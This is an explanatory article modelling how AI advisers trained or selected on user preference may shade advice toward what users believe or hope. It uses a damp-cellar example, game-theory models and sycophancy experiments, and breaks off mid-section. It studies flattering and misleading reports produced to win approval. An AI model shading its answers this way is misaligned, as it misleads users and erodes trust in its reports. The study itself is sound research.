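# How AI advisers that compete to be chosen may bend their advice toward what users already believe

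## What it means for an adviser to be rewarded for being chosen

An adviser is any person or system that reports to a user on something the user cannot fully check. Doctors, weather forecasters and AI chatbots that answer questions are all advisers in this sense. An adviser may receive an accuracy reward, which is higher when its reports turn out close to the truth, or a selection reward, which is higher when the user picks it or its answer over a rival's. Both rewards often favor the same report, because most users want the truth and will drop an adviser they catch in an error. But they can favor different reports when the user has to choose before she learns the truth and has little besides her own beliefs to judge by.

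Since at least the early 1980s, economists have studied advisers who have their own motives. The problem now matters in practice for AI because developers train and compare chatbots partly by asking people which answers they prefer.

### One user, two advisers

Suppose a homeowner finds damp in her cellar. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the cause is a leaking pipe and a 40% chance that it is groundwater. She describes the cellar to two AI advisers, reads both answers and keeps her subscription to one of them. Nobody will open the wall for months.

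Her 60% is her prior: what she believes before hearing the advice, expressed as a probability. An adviser may also hold a signal, a piece of imperfect evidence about the truth. Say that the pattern of stains she describes turns up in 75% of cellars with a groundwater problem and in 25% of cellars with a leaking pipe. Bayes' rule combines the prior and the signal into a posterior, the belief that someone should hold after seeing the evidence. It weighs each explanation by how likely it was beforehand and by how well it predicts the stains:

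P(pipe, given the stains) = (0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75) = 0.15 / 0.45 = 1/3

An adviser that starts from the homeowner's 60% and sees the stains should therefore report about 33%. Groundwater is now the more likely explanation, but it is far from certain.

It is not obvious what counts as a "belief" in an AI system. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) applies Bayes' rule to language models and treats a model's belief as the probability it states when asked, without assuming anything about the model's internal workings. An AI adviser's "best estimate" can be defined in the same way, as the probability it would state based on the evidence alone.

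The adviser does not have to report 33%. Its answer is cheap talk, meaning that it is free to send and the user cannot verify it when she receives it. Cheap talk can still carry information, and Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain when it does, using the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability while the employer does not. If Sally would enjoy a demanding job only when she is able, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability, she will claim to be able either way, and the employer learns nothing from the claim.

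When the first Sally tells the truth and the employer trusts her, they are in equilibrium, meaning that neither would gain by changing strategy while the other's stayed the same. There is another equilibrium in which Sally talks nonsense and the employer ignores her, since she has no reason to be truthful if she will be ignored, and the employer has no reason to listen to nonsense. So a proof that an honest equilibrium exists does not guarantee that advice will be honest.

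Many cases fall between the two Sallys. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an informed sender whose report leads a receiver to take an action that affects them both. In their equilibria, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in. Farrell and Rabin summarize the lesson as talk having to become vaguer as the two parties' interests move further apart.

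An adviser rewarded only for being chosen is like the second Sally, since it gains when the homeowner chooses it, whether or not the pipe leaks. But the homeowner is in a better position than Sally's employer because she can compare two reports and may know a few things about her house that one of them contradicts.

### Paying for accuracy

The standard accuracy reward comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worried that forecasters might predict something other than what they expected, because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will score than to work out the weather. He called this "playing the system". Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that leaves nothing to play for. Take the probability that the forecaster gave to an event, subtract it from 1 if the event happened and from 0 if it did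 not, and square the difference. Lower scores are better. (Brier added up the squares for every possible outcome, so that his score for rain or no rain runs from 0 to 2. Counting only one outcome halves it and changes nothing else.)

Let the adviser's best estimate be p and its report q. Its expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The report has no effect on the last term, and the term before it is zero only when q equals p, so only an honest report minimizes the expected penalty. In the cellar example, where p is 1/3, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.22. Echoing the homeowner's 60% raises it to 0.29, and ruling out the pipe raises it to 0.33.

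Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if a forecaster can get the best expected score only by reporting her true belief. Tying pay to the truth is not enough to achieve this. One of their counterexamples is the linear score, which pays the forecaster the probability she gave to whatever happened. This rewards false confidence, because an adviser who thinks an event has a 1/3 chance of happening expects 0.56 for reporting 1/3 and 0.67 for reporting zero.

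A proper score also rewards knowledge. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster with no skill who forecast 30% every time would have scored 0.42, where lower is better, while the actual forecasts, which varied by occasion, scored 0.19. Forecasting tournaments still use proper scores. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper.

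This kind of reward has two requirements that advice often fails to meet. Somebody has to find out the truth and use it to set the adviser's reward, and that reward has to depend only on the adviser's own score. A prize for whichever of two forecasters scores better is a selection reward, even though accuracy decides the winner.

### Paying for selection

The simplest selection reward is 1 for the adviser the user picks and 0 for the other. Hörner and Onuchic (2026) use this reward in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, which models two speakers, one informed and one ignorant, who care only about being picked. A judge with some imperfect knowledge of her own tries to pick the informed speaker. The truth affects the speakers' payoffs only through her choice.

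The best report for an adviser that wants to be chosen then depends on how the user chooses. If the homeowner keeps whichever adviser comes closer to her own view, a report of 60% beats a report of 33%. If she takes certainty as a sign of competence, a report of zero beats both. But she may know that her water bill has not gone up, which would give her reason to doubt an adviser that confidently blames a burst pipe. The honest report would then have a better chance.

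OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a model is rewarded in training. The model writes responses, the developer rates them using a mix of reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated kind of response more likely. If agreeable answers get higher ratings, the model will produce more of them, whether or not anything inside it represents approval as a goal. We can use the payoffs and strategies of game theory to work out what behavior this pressure would produce.

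When training AI advisers, developers collect preference comparisons, in which a person chooses between two answers to the same query, and use them as one source of reward. Hörner and Onuchic treat this as the leading application of their model, and note that developers can also use the comparisons to decide which system to deploy. OpenAI tests candidate versions on a small share of its users, looking at side-by-side preferences, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and patterns of use.

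Public rankings also influence which models are chosen. Arena, the best-known ranking site, explains its procedure in *How It Works*. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, votes for one, and only then learns which models they were. The votes count toward a public leaderboard, and the site shares some of the feedback with developers. When it was called LMArena, the site told voters that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and which models they release.

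The market also selects advisers, as people keep using one product and abandon another. The homeowner's subscription is one such choice. Agreeing with users may help an adviser here too, since *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports earlier experiments in which users rated flattering answers as better and were more willing to return to them.

These settings differ in how likely the person choosing is to find out whether the advice was right. A rater or an Arena voter compares two answers, usually without learning which was right. Arena voters also don't know which model wrote each answer, so a model's good reputation can't help it win. A subscriber stays for months, so she may still be using the adviser when the plumber opens the wall, and she can cancel if the advice was bad.

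### Shading, and what resembles it

Shading means reporting something other than one's best estimate because the altered report is more likely to be chosen. It overlaps with sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user beyond what the evidence warrants. Sycophancy can have any cause, whereas a report is shaded only if it was altered for that reason, and a shaded report need not agree with what the user already believes.

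Shading is hardest to distinguish from proper respect for the user's evidence. If the homeowner adds that the wall is wettest on days when she runs the washing machine, an adviser should raise its estimate for the pipe. Her opinion alone is also evidence, because she has seen the cellar and the adviser has not. But in the calculation above, the adviser already used that opinion when it started from 60%. If she only repeats it and the adviser raises its estimate back up from 33%, the adviser has counted the same evidence twice.

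Atwell and colleagues try to isolate the unwarranted part of a model's shift toward a user's opinion. They ask the model for a probability with no opinion in the prompt, with an unnamed third party's opinion, and with the same opinion stated as the user's own. They treat any extra shift toward the user's opinion, compared with the third party's, as sycophantic. This is a sensible but imperfect control, since a user may know more about her own affairs than a stranger does.

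An adviser that gives a user's claim too much weight may not be seeking her approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that four recent frontier models adopted a user's false claim about as often when only a private grader would see the answer as when the user would. They conclude that such deference is largely a general habit of revising answers in light of whatever the prompt contains. This weakens the case that models defer to please the user who will read the answer. Rewarding advisers for being chosen could still contribute, because a habit strengthened by training on people's choices could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

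Tone is easier to separate from shading, at least in principle. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, allows an assistant to empathise with the user's view but holds that the factual content of its answer to an objective question should not depend on how she phrases it. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks its models to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". An adviser can tell the homeowner that a pipe was a reasonable first guess and that the stains make groundwater about twice as likely. If it said only that a pipe "could well be" the cause, the statement would be true but would leave her with the wrong odds. Anthropic counts such selective emphasis as deception when it creates a false impression. A workable test is whether the kinder wording changes the probability the user takes away.

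The test is less clear-cut in real conversations, because a good answer for a beginner may also differ in content from a good answer for an expert. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found no settled definition that separates sycophancy from personalisation. None of the measurement methods they reviewed involved asking people whether they found the answers sycophantic.

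An adviser can be honest and wrong. If the posterior probability of a leak is 1/3, the pipe will be leaking in one such case out of three, and an adviser that reported 33% will have acted properly in all of them. Shapira and colleagues accordingly judge a model's revisions by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer proves correct. Likewise, an adviser that reported 60% to please the homeowner shaded its advice even if the plumber finds a leak. Atwell and colleagues found that sycophancy sometimes reduced a model's reasoning errors, because the model otherwise responded too little to evidence. A single outcome is therefore weak evidence of whether an adviser shaded its advice. A better test holds the evidence fixed and changes something that should affect only the user's choice of adviser, such as how strongly she insists on her view. An honest error would stay the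 same, so a change in the advice points to shading.

The advice can shift in either direction. Pandering means shifting it toward the user's prior, or toward answers she will find plausible, as when the adviser in the cellar case raises its estimate from 33% to 50%. Exaggeration means shifting it away from one's best estimate toward an extreme in order to stand out, as when the adviser cuts the 33% to 5%. Here the two move the estimate in opposite directions, but they can look similar to the user. If the stains had pointed to the pipe, the same calculation would have given 82%. A report of 99% would then be an exaggeration, but the homeowner, who suspected the pipe all along, might well hear it as agreement.

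The definition of a selection reward thus doesn't determine which way it pushes advice. Most earlier models of advisers who care about their reputation predict a slant toward the listener's prior beliefs, as Hörner and Onuchic recount, although a few predict the opposite. In their own model, the informed speaker can do best by telling the truth. How much an adviser slants its advice, if at all, should depend on what the user knows independently, what the rival reports, and how the user chooses when both answers seem credible.

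## Why agreeing with the user makes an adviser look competent

A user who cannot check an answer can still compare it with what she already believes. If she has any confidence in her own judgment, an adviser that agrees with her will look more likely to be competent. An adviser competing to keep her as a user therefore has an incentive to agree. This is true even if she reasons perfectly and wants only the truth.

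Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) gave an early account of this problem within a firm. A supervisor wants a worker to put effort into investigating a question, but can evaluate him only by her own subjective judgment. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the model. The supervisor has a rough estimate of the answer, and she pays the worker more the closer his report comes to it. This works well as long as the worker knows nothing about her estimate. Because she is also trying to estimate the truth, his best guess at her estimate is then his best guess at the truth. Once he can find out what she thinks, he earns more by moving his report toward her estimate, and the firm learns nothing from the time he spends studying her opinions. Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest.

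A post on Overcoming Bias objects that real bosses of yes-men tend to announce their opinions, whereas a boss in the model should hide hers until the last moment. The post suggests that bosses want visible agreement to show to their own superiors. Chatbot users often announce their opinions too, for more innocent reasons. If a homeowner writes "I think it's a leaking pipe" before asking for a diagnosis, she can no longer use her guess to check the answer, and she has no other way to check it.

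### What a careful user infers

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) showed in *Media Bias and Reputation* that a rational reader who is unsure how good a news outlet is thinks better of it when its reports match her expectations.

The damp cellar example shows why. The homeowner still thinks there is a 60% chance that the pipe is the cause and a 40% chance that it's groundwater, but now her adviser names only one cause. A strong adviser is always right, while a weak adviser's evidence points to the true cause 70% of the time, whichever cause it is. She thinks her adviser is equally likely to be strong or weak, and she expects an honest answer.

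A strong adviser blames the pipe exactly as often as the pipe is at fault, which is 60% of the time. A weak adviser blames it less often:

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

Bayes' rule then gives her belief about the adviser after each answer:

P(strong, given "pipe") = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.54) ≈ 0.53
P(strong, given "groundwater") = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.46) ≈ 0.47

Her reasoning is sound. Pipes are the more common cause, so a weak adviser will wrongly blame groundwater more often than it wrongly blames pipes. A surprising answer is therefore more likely to have come from a weak adviser.

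A weak adviser whose evidence points to groundwater should combine that evidence with the prior and give groundwater a probability of 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.18), or about 61%, so its honest answer is groundwater. But if the adviser cares only about how likely the user thinks it is to be strong, it does better by blaming the pipe, because she then puts that probability at 0.53 instead of 0.47. A strong adviser that knows the cause is groundwater has the same incentive.

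A homeowner who knew about this temptation would give advisers less credit for agreeing with her. Suppose strong advisers stay honest, while weak ones with evidence of groundwater blame the pipe anyway about 13% of the time. Weak advisers then blame the pipe 60% of the time, just as strong ones do. She can't learn anything about an adviser's quality from its answer, and no adviser gains by changing its answer, so this is an equilibrium. Some pandering remains, but in this example it only reduces a weak adviser's accuracy from 70% to about 69%.

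The weak adviser gains very little from this pandering. If everyone were honest, the homeowner would on average put a weak adviser's chance of being strong at 49.8%, and pandering raises that to 50%. Strong advisers lose as much as weak ones gain, and the homeowner gets slightly worse advice. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, slanted news can even leave everyone worse off, including the outlets.

As Hörner and Onuchic recount, Gentzkow and Shapiro's argument implies that outlets whose audiences start with different priors will slant their news in different directions. A chatbot answers each user separately, so the same incentive could lead it to slant each answer toward that user's prior. If a neighbor with an identical cellar put the probability of groundwater at 60%, an adviser could look competent to both of them by telling each what she already suspected.

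### What changes if the truth may come out

Suppose that, with probability q, a plumber opens the wall before the homeowner decides whether to renew her subscription. If that happens, she can judge the adviser by whether it was right. Strong advisers are always right and weak ones are right 70% of the time, so an adviser that was wrong must be weak, and one that was right is strong with probability 1 / 1.7, or about 0.59.

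Consider again the weak adviser with evidence of groundwater. If the wall stays shut, switching its answer to the pipe raises its reputation by 0.061, the gap between the two beliefs above before rounding. If the plumber opens the wall, "groundwater" will prove right 61% of the time and "pipe" 39% of the time, so switching costs it (0.61 − 0.39) × 0.59, or about 0.128. Honesty pays when the expected cost of switching is greater than the expected gain:

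q × 0.128 > (1 − q) × 0.061

This holds once q exceeds about 0.32. A strong adviser gains the same amount from saying "pipe", since the homeowner hears the same answer, but it expects to lose more if the wall is opened. It knows that the cause is groundwater, so an open wall would certainly prove "pipe" wrong and it would lose the full 0.59. The strong adviser therefore does better by being honest once q exceeds about 0.09. The weak adviser expects to lose less from a check because its dishonest answer might turn out to be correct.

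If q lies between these two values, only weak advisers are tempted to pander. An occasional check is therefore enough to stop the best advisers from pandering, but not the least reliable ones. Gentzkow and Shapiro likewise predict less slant when readers get independent evidence about the truth. q is close to zero for a rater who compares two chatbot answers without looking anything up.

It also matters which answers the user checks. Suppose the homeowner calls a plumber only when the adviser contradicts her, because agreement gives her no reason to investigate. Blaming the pipe then always earns 0.53. Saying "groundwater" earns the weak adviser 0.47 if she never checks, and only 0.61 × 0.59, or about 0.36, on average if she does. The weak adviser therefore never gains from honesty, however large q is. A strong adviser now gains from honesty only if q exceeds about 0.50, because contradicting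 her helps it only when it is proved right.

*Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) studies advice that goes untested in this way. An expert recommends either a safe option, which reveals nothing about the expert's judgment, or a risky one, which visibly succeeds or fails if the client tries it. If well-regarded experts have enough to lose from failure relative to what they would gain from success, those with the best reputations demand the strongest evidence before recommending the risky option.

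When nobody opens the wall, other advisers can serve as a partial check. This is how competition can reduce slant in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, where a rival outlet's report helps readers notice when a story is wrong. Suppose q is zero but the homeowner also hears from a second adviser, which is honest, equally likely to be strong or weak, and makes its errors independently. The weak adviser's gain from blaming the pipe falls from 0.061 to about 0.024, because the second adviser will probably say "groundwater". With two such rivals, honesty pays. (A strong adviser is better off being honest with just one.)

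This calculation assumes that the rivals are honest and independent. If they also echoed the homeowner's suspicion, pandering would look like consensus. Gentzkow and Shapiro's result concerns independently owned outlets, so it doesn't cover several brands with one owner.

### Why full honesty fails even when the truth always comes out

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational Cheap Talk*, show that advice usually isn't honest even if the user always learns the truth eventually. In their model, an evaluator always sees what happened and compares it with the expert's report. The expert has no stake in what anyone does with the advice and wants only to seem well informed.

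Their simplest case has two possible states and an expert who doesn't know its own ability. In the cellar example, an adviser that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak would expect its evidence to be right 85% of the time. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium as long as the homeowner's prior for the pipe is between 15% and 85%. If her prior is 90% instead, an adviser with evidence of groundwater would still think the pipe was the more likely cause, at about 61%, so it would blame the pipe to have the best chance of being right. This would be a sincere guess, but the homeowner would not learn of the evidence against it.

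Honesty is harder to sustain when the answer can be any number. Suppose the homeowner expects the repair to cost $1,000, the adviser's evidence alone points to $2,000, and the two deserve equal weight. The adviser's best estimate is then $1,500. If she expects honesty and hears $1,500, she can work out that its evidence pointed to $2,000. When the bill arrives, she will judge the adviser by how close that evidence came. Because the adviser expects a bill of about $1,500, it can expect to look more accurate if she thinks its evidence pointed to $1,500. It can give her that impression by reporting $1,250, halfway between its best estimate and her original one.

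She might learn to expect this and correct for it, but then the adviser would have a reason to shade its report further. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when evidence varies continuously and reveals something about the expert's ability, a fully honest equilibrium exists only for special combinations of the prior and the way the expert values its reputation. Honesty is easier to sustain when there are only two possible answers, because the adviser would have to switch from one to the other, and a small temptation may not justify the switch. On a continuous scale, it can shade its report by a dollar, so honesty requires that even the smallest change bring no gain, whatever evidence the adviser has.

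The expert has no reason to shade its advice, however, if the user has no prior expectations to shade it toward. It also reports honestly if its evidence is either exactly right or worthless, because any figure other than the one it saw has no chance of being exactly right.

The adviser can still convey some information. Ottaviani and Sørensen (1999) found in *Professional Advice*, an earlier paper on the same problem, that the most informative equilibrium uses at most two messages. The adviser can credibly tell the homeowner that the repair will cost more than she expects, but not how much more. This vagueness comes only from the adviser's wish to look competent, whereas Crawford and Sobel's sender has to be vague because of a conflict over what the receiver should do. A rational user learns less than the adviser could have told her, but she is not misled on average because she knows how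 informative a vague answer is. A user who takes the adviser's numbers at face value could be misled.

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, competition doesn't help if the experts' errors are independent, even if each expert wants to look better than the others. This is consistent with Gentzkow and Shapiro's result, in which rivals help by supplying missing evidence about the truth, because no such evidence is missing here. But Ottaviani and Sørensen's result does not cover cases where the expert with the best reputation gets the entire reward. Hörner and Onuchic also show that a user who actively chooses between two advisers can remove the incentive to pander.

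### When disagreement looks competent

The same reasoning can favor contradicting the user. In the earlier example with two possible causes and no chance of anyone opening the wall, suppose the homeowner instead thinks there is an 80% chance that the pipe is to blame. A weak adviser with evidence of groundwater would then still think the pipe more likely, at about 63%. Honest weak advisers would therefore always blame the pipe, and only strong ones would ever say "groundwater". Hearing "groundwater" would convince her that the adviser was strong, while hearing "pipe" would lower her estimate of that chance to about 44%. A weak adviser could then impress her by contradicting her, even though it thought she was probably right.

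In both versions, weak advisers look more competent if they disagree with the user as often as strong advisers do. When her prior is 60%, honest weak advisers say "groundwater", the answer she thinks less likely, 46% of the time, and strong ones say it 40% of the time, so weak advisers gain by agreeing with her more often. When her prior is 80%, honest weak advisers never say "groundwater" and strong ones say it 20% of the time, so weak advisers gain by disagreeing with her more often.

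In the model from Levy's *Anti-herding and Strategic Consultation* (2004), as Lukyanov's *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (2026) explains it, an expert can contradict public information to appear well informed, because experts with more precise private information have more reason to go against what is publicly known. The expert's concern for reputation also affects whether it consults an adviser.

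In *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996), a manager makes a series of investment decisions and wants to look like a fast learner. At first he exaggerates his own information, but later he becomes too conservative and won't change his investments when new information arrives. Lukyanov studies a related form of stubbornness in forecasters who publish one forecast and may later revise it. Changing her mind can cast doubt on a forecaster's competence, so she may stand by her first forecast despite new evidence, especially after hearing that a colleague agrees with it.

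Ottaviani and Sørensen find that an expert that knows how good its information is may want to exaggerate its estimate, because people with better information tend to hold more extreme views. In their model, the evaluator's skepticism limits the exaggeration. In Prendergast and Stole's model, exaggeration persists because the manager makes the decision himself and his exaggeration shows up in what he does. A chatbot would have a reason to sound bold if its users expect weak systems to be cautious, and a reason to agree with its users if they blame surprising answers on error.

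### What people do when they are paid to be believed

Laboratory experiments offer some support for these models. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, evaluators judged reporters by comparing their reports with what happened. As the theory predicts, reporters were more likely to tell the truth when the outcome was more uncertain, because they then had a weaker prior to shade their reports toward.

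In *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, Thaler (2021) tested whether a reward for seeming truthful makes people less truthful. He assigned American social media users to be senders or receivers. The receivers first gave their opinions on politically charged questions of fact, such as whether undocumented immigrants in Texas had a higher or lower rate of violent felonies than US citizens. The senders saw the correct answer and chose a true or false message for each opinion a receiver might hold. The receivers then rated how likely the message was to be true. Some senders earned more for higher ratings, while the others' pay did not depend on the ratings.

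Paying senders for high ratings made them 7.3 percentage points more likely to send false messages, an increase of about a third. The increase came from false messages that suited the receiver's party. Receivers knew how their senders earned money, yet they rated the senders paid for high ratings as just as truthful as the others. Real users may therefore be less wary of agreement than the homeowner who discounts it.

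These senders resembled the strong adviser with q equal to zero, since they knew the truth and their pay depended on ratings made before the receivers learned it. But the temptation in the cellar also depends on weak advisers making honest mistakes, and Thaler's senders could not make such mistakes because they knew the truth. A fully rational receiver who expected honest messages would have believed all of them, so the senders would have gained nothing by lying.

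Thaler's explanation is motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge evidence more favorably when it supports what one would like to be true. Among receivers with the same prior, senders paid for ratings were 7.1 points more likely to send a false message when it suited the receiver's party than when the truth did. A second experiment removed the prior's influence by asking each receiver for a number she thought equally likely to be too high or too low. The sender then chose whether to tell her that the true figure was higher or lower. A rational receiver would find both messages equally believable. Senders paid for ratings were still 14.5 points more likely to choose the false message when it suited the receiver's party, while the other senders showed no such pattern.

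Most senders were willing to pay to learn a receiver's party before answering a political question, and they used what they learned to send more false messages. They also overestimated how much party would affect the receivers' ratings, so some of their pandering catered to a bias that was weaker than they thought.

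## What happens when users value agreement for its own sake

A homeowner who mistakes agreement for competence still wants the truth, so she can change her mind about her adviser when a plumber opens the wall and finds that the advice was wrong. If she enjoys agreement itself, she may keep the adviser anyway. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) offers a psychological reason. People care about how others see them and want to think well of themselves, so they are likely to seek out conversations that help them do so. They also want certain things to be true. Someone who campaigned for a new rail line would like to hear that it will pay for itself, and a homeowner with a damp cellar that the repair will be cheap.

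### Accuracy plus the user's perceived welfare

In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) model an AI that knows more than the user about a fact that matters to her. The AI's objective combines the accuracy of its advice with the user's welfare as she perceives it. She feels better off when she believes something welcome, true or not, so the AI has an incentive to tilt its message toward what she would like to believe. An AI trained partly on checks of correctness and partly on user ratings would face roughly the same two pressures.

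A stripped-down example, simpler than Egorov and Sonin's own model, produces the same pattern of results. The homeowner expects the repair to cost $2,000, give or take $1,000 (one standard deviation), and hopes that it will cost $1,000. The adviser knows the true cost and quotes her a figure. No explanation is perfectly clear, so the figure she takes away differs from the quote by about $500 in either direction. The adviser chooses the quote that minimizes

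(quote − true cost)² + (her belief after the advice − her hope)²

The first term penalizes inaccuracy and the second penalizes leaving her disappointed.

Suppose she takes the quote at face value. Bayes' rule then has her put 80% of the weight on what she hears and 20% on what she expected before. The adviser does best with

quote = 0.61 × true cost + 0.49 × hope − 0.10 × expectation

If the repair will cost $3,000, the adviser quotes about $2,120. On average, its quotes are about $490 too low, and this average error is the tilt. The quotes also respond less to the facts, since an extra $100 in the true cost adds only $61 to the quote. The penalty for disappointment grows faster the further the user's belief is from her hope, so the adviser understates the cost most when the news is worst.

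### Users who see the tilt coming

Egorov and Sonin compare sophisticated users, who anticipate the distortion, with users who underestimate the AI's incentive to please them. Sophisticated users correct for the predictable part of the distortion, but they still learn less than they would from an honest adviser, because the AI's messages depend less on the truth.

In the cellar example, a sophisticated homeowner knows how the adviser sets its quotes and corrects for it. When the adviser takes her corrections into account, it quotes half the true cost, and she adds $1,000 to what she hears. This leaves her with no bias on average. But the quotes for cheap and expensive repairs are now closer together, while the figure she takes away is still off by about $500, so she has more trouble telling cheap repairs from expensive ones.

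| | Quote if the true cost is $3,000 | Her belief afterwards, on average | Typical error if she hopes for $1,000 | Typical error if she hopes for $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest adviser, trusting user | $3,000 | $2,800 | $450 | $450 |
| Shading adviser, naive user | $2,120 | $2,100 | $760 | $650 |
| Shading adviser, sophisticated user | $1,500 | $2,500 | $710 | $710 |

(The quotes and beliefs are for a user who hopes for $1,000. The typical error is the root-mean-square gap between her belief and the true cost, over all the costs she considers possible. With no advice it would be $1,000.)

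Egorov and Sonin show that users' sophistication can also make the messages themselves worse. A naive homeowner raises her estimate by $80 when the quote goes up by $100. A sophisticated one knows that the adviser plays down differences, so she raises hers by the full $100. Each dollar of shading therefore spares her more disappointment, so the adviser shades more. It gains nothing from this on average, since she corrects for the shading, but it can't go back to honesty on its own, because if it quoted $3,000 for a $3,000 repair, she would expect to pay $4,000.

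Sophistication still helps her when she hopes for $1,000, because it removes a large bias. But if she hopes for the $2,000 she expects, there is no average bias to remove, and her beliefs would be more accurate if she were naive.

Egorov and Sonin also find that the less people know, the less informative and more tilted the advice they receive. If the naive homeowner already knew the cost to within $500, she would rely less on the adviser, which would gain less from shading its quote. The quote would then rise by $80 for every extra $100 of true cost, and the average tilt would fall from $490 to $400.

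### When hopes and expectations differ

Egorov and Sonin find that political distortion is milder when a person's preferences and prior beliefs coincide, and most damaging when they diverge. An echo chamber, where a user already believes what she wants to believe and the AI tells her she is right, is therefore not the worst case, though one might expect it to be.

The average tilt in the naive homeowner's quotes is 0.49 times the gap between her hope and her expectation. If she both hopes for and expects a $2,000 bill, the average tilt is zero, because an honest answer will on average be welcome. Similarly, if a voter favors a tariff and already thinks it will lower prices, the AI can please him without shifting its advice much. If he favors it but suspects it will raise prices, the AI would have to shift its advice more to please him, and his suspicion may well be correct.

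This can make naive users disagree even when they started with the same beliefs. Imagine a neighbor with an identical cellar who also expects a $2,000 bill, but hopes it will be $3,000 because she is claiming the cost from her builder. If both women take their quotes at face value, the first will on average end up expecting a bill of about $1,610 and the neighbor one of about $2,390, even though the adviser had the same facts about both cellars. Egorov and Sonin conclude that such users mistake political accommodation for information, which polarizes and radicalizes them.

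Experiments suggest that other effects of AI advice can outweigh this one. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that consulting a moderately sycophantic AI made people's choices less polarized, even though sycophancy by itself made them more polarized. The paper suggests that the AI also raised points people had neglected, which were more likely to count against their initial view. Only 6 of the 249 experts asked for predictions expected this combination. In trials on British political issues, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that researching an issue with a chatbot taught people as much as searching the web, even when the researchers told the chatbot to be sycophantic. Neither finding contradicts the model, since tilted advice can still be informative. The naive homeowner's typical error is $760, compared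 with $1,000 if she had no advice.

### Testing an AI for tilt

Egorov and Sonin show that a researcher can test how far an AI's political advice responds to the truth by changing the user's stated preferences and stated prior beliefs independently of each other. This method is useful because she can't change the truth itself, for example by making a tariff raise prices in one conversation and lower them in another.

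The cellar example shows why this could work. If the hope, the expectation and the true cost all rise by $1,000, the quote must also rise by $1,000, because nothing else about the problem has changed. Raising only the hope adds $490 to the naive homeowner's quote, and raising only the expectation lowers it by about $100. Together these add about $390, so the response to the true cost must be the remaining $610. The researcher can measure the first two effects by editing the prompt and find the third by subtraction.

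The sign of the second effect also helps distinguish two kinds of adviser. If the homeowner expects a larger bill, an adviser trying to spare her disappointment quotes her slightly less, because there is more bad feeling to offset. An adviser that gives too much weight to whatever users claim would quote her more. The general habit of deference described by Shapira and colleagues would produce the higher quote. They also found that the internal components behind a model's deference to users help it revise answers in light of other information, so suppressing the deference directly could make the model worse at using good evidence.

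The subtraction works only if the AI treats a user's stated hopes and stated beliefs separately. A model told only how someone votes may infer both the person's hopes and their beliefs. *AI Pandering* (2026) describes an audit in which language models play users with various political personas and talk to ChatGPT and Grok, to test whether the two systems describe politics differently to different users. Such an audit can reveal tailoring, but a persona usually combines what a voter wants with what she believes, so it would be hard to tell which the chatbot responded to. Advice can also be slanted for reasons unrelated to the user. *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* blames some poor advice on the models' available sources, since many news sites block AI crawlers while some campaign websites stay open to them.

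### Why competition may not help

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, a rival outlet can discourage a newspaper from slanting its reports, because readers want the truth and the rival's reports help them spot errors. In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) ask what happens if readers like to see their beliefs confirmed.

In their model a newspaper receives some data, d, and prints a figure, n, for a reader who believes the figure is b. She dislikes news that contradicts her, which costs her a(n − b)², and she also dislikes slant, which costs her c(n − d)². The numbers a and c measure how strongly she feels about each. A newspaper with no competitors, whose readers all share the belief b, does best by giving them the mixture they enjoy most:

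n = (a × b + c × d) / (a + c)

If readers care only about accuracy, the newspaper prints the data. If they care equally about accuracy and agreement with their beliefs, it prints a figure halfway between the data and what they believe. Even readers with no initial bias get muted news, because they don't want to change their minds.

If a second newspaper enters the market and the readers all share a belief, both papers print the same slanted figure as the monopolist did, and competition only lowers the price. Adding more papers doesn't change this. A paper that printed the plain data would lose its readers, because they prefer the slanted version.

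When readers disagree, competition can make the slant worse. Suppose their beliefs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, they care equally about agreement and accuracy, and the data give a value of 0.2. A monopolist that wants to keep every reader slants toward the middle and prints 0.1. Two rivals divide the audience and slant in opposite directions, toward −1.5 and 1.5, so one prints −0.65 and the other 0.85. Each rival's target is 50% farther from the center than the belief of its most extreme reader.

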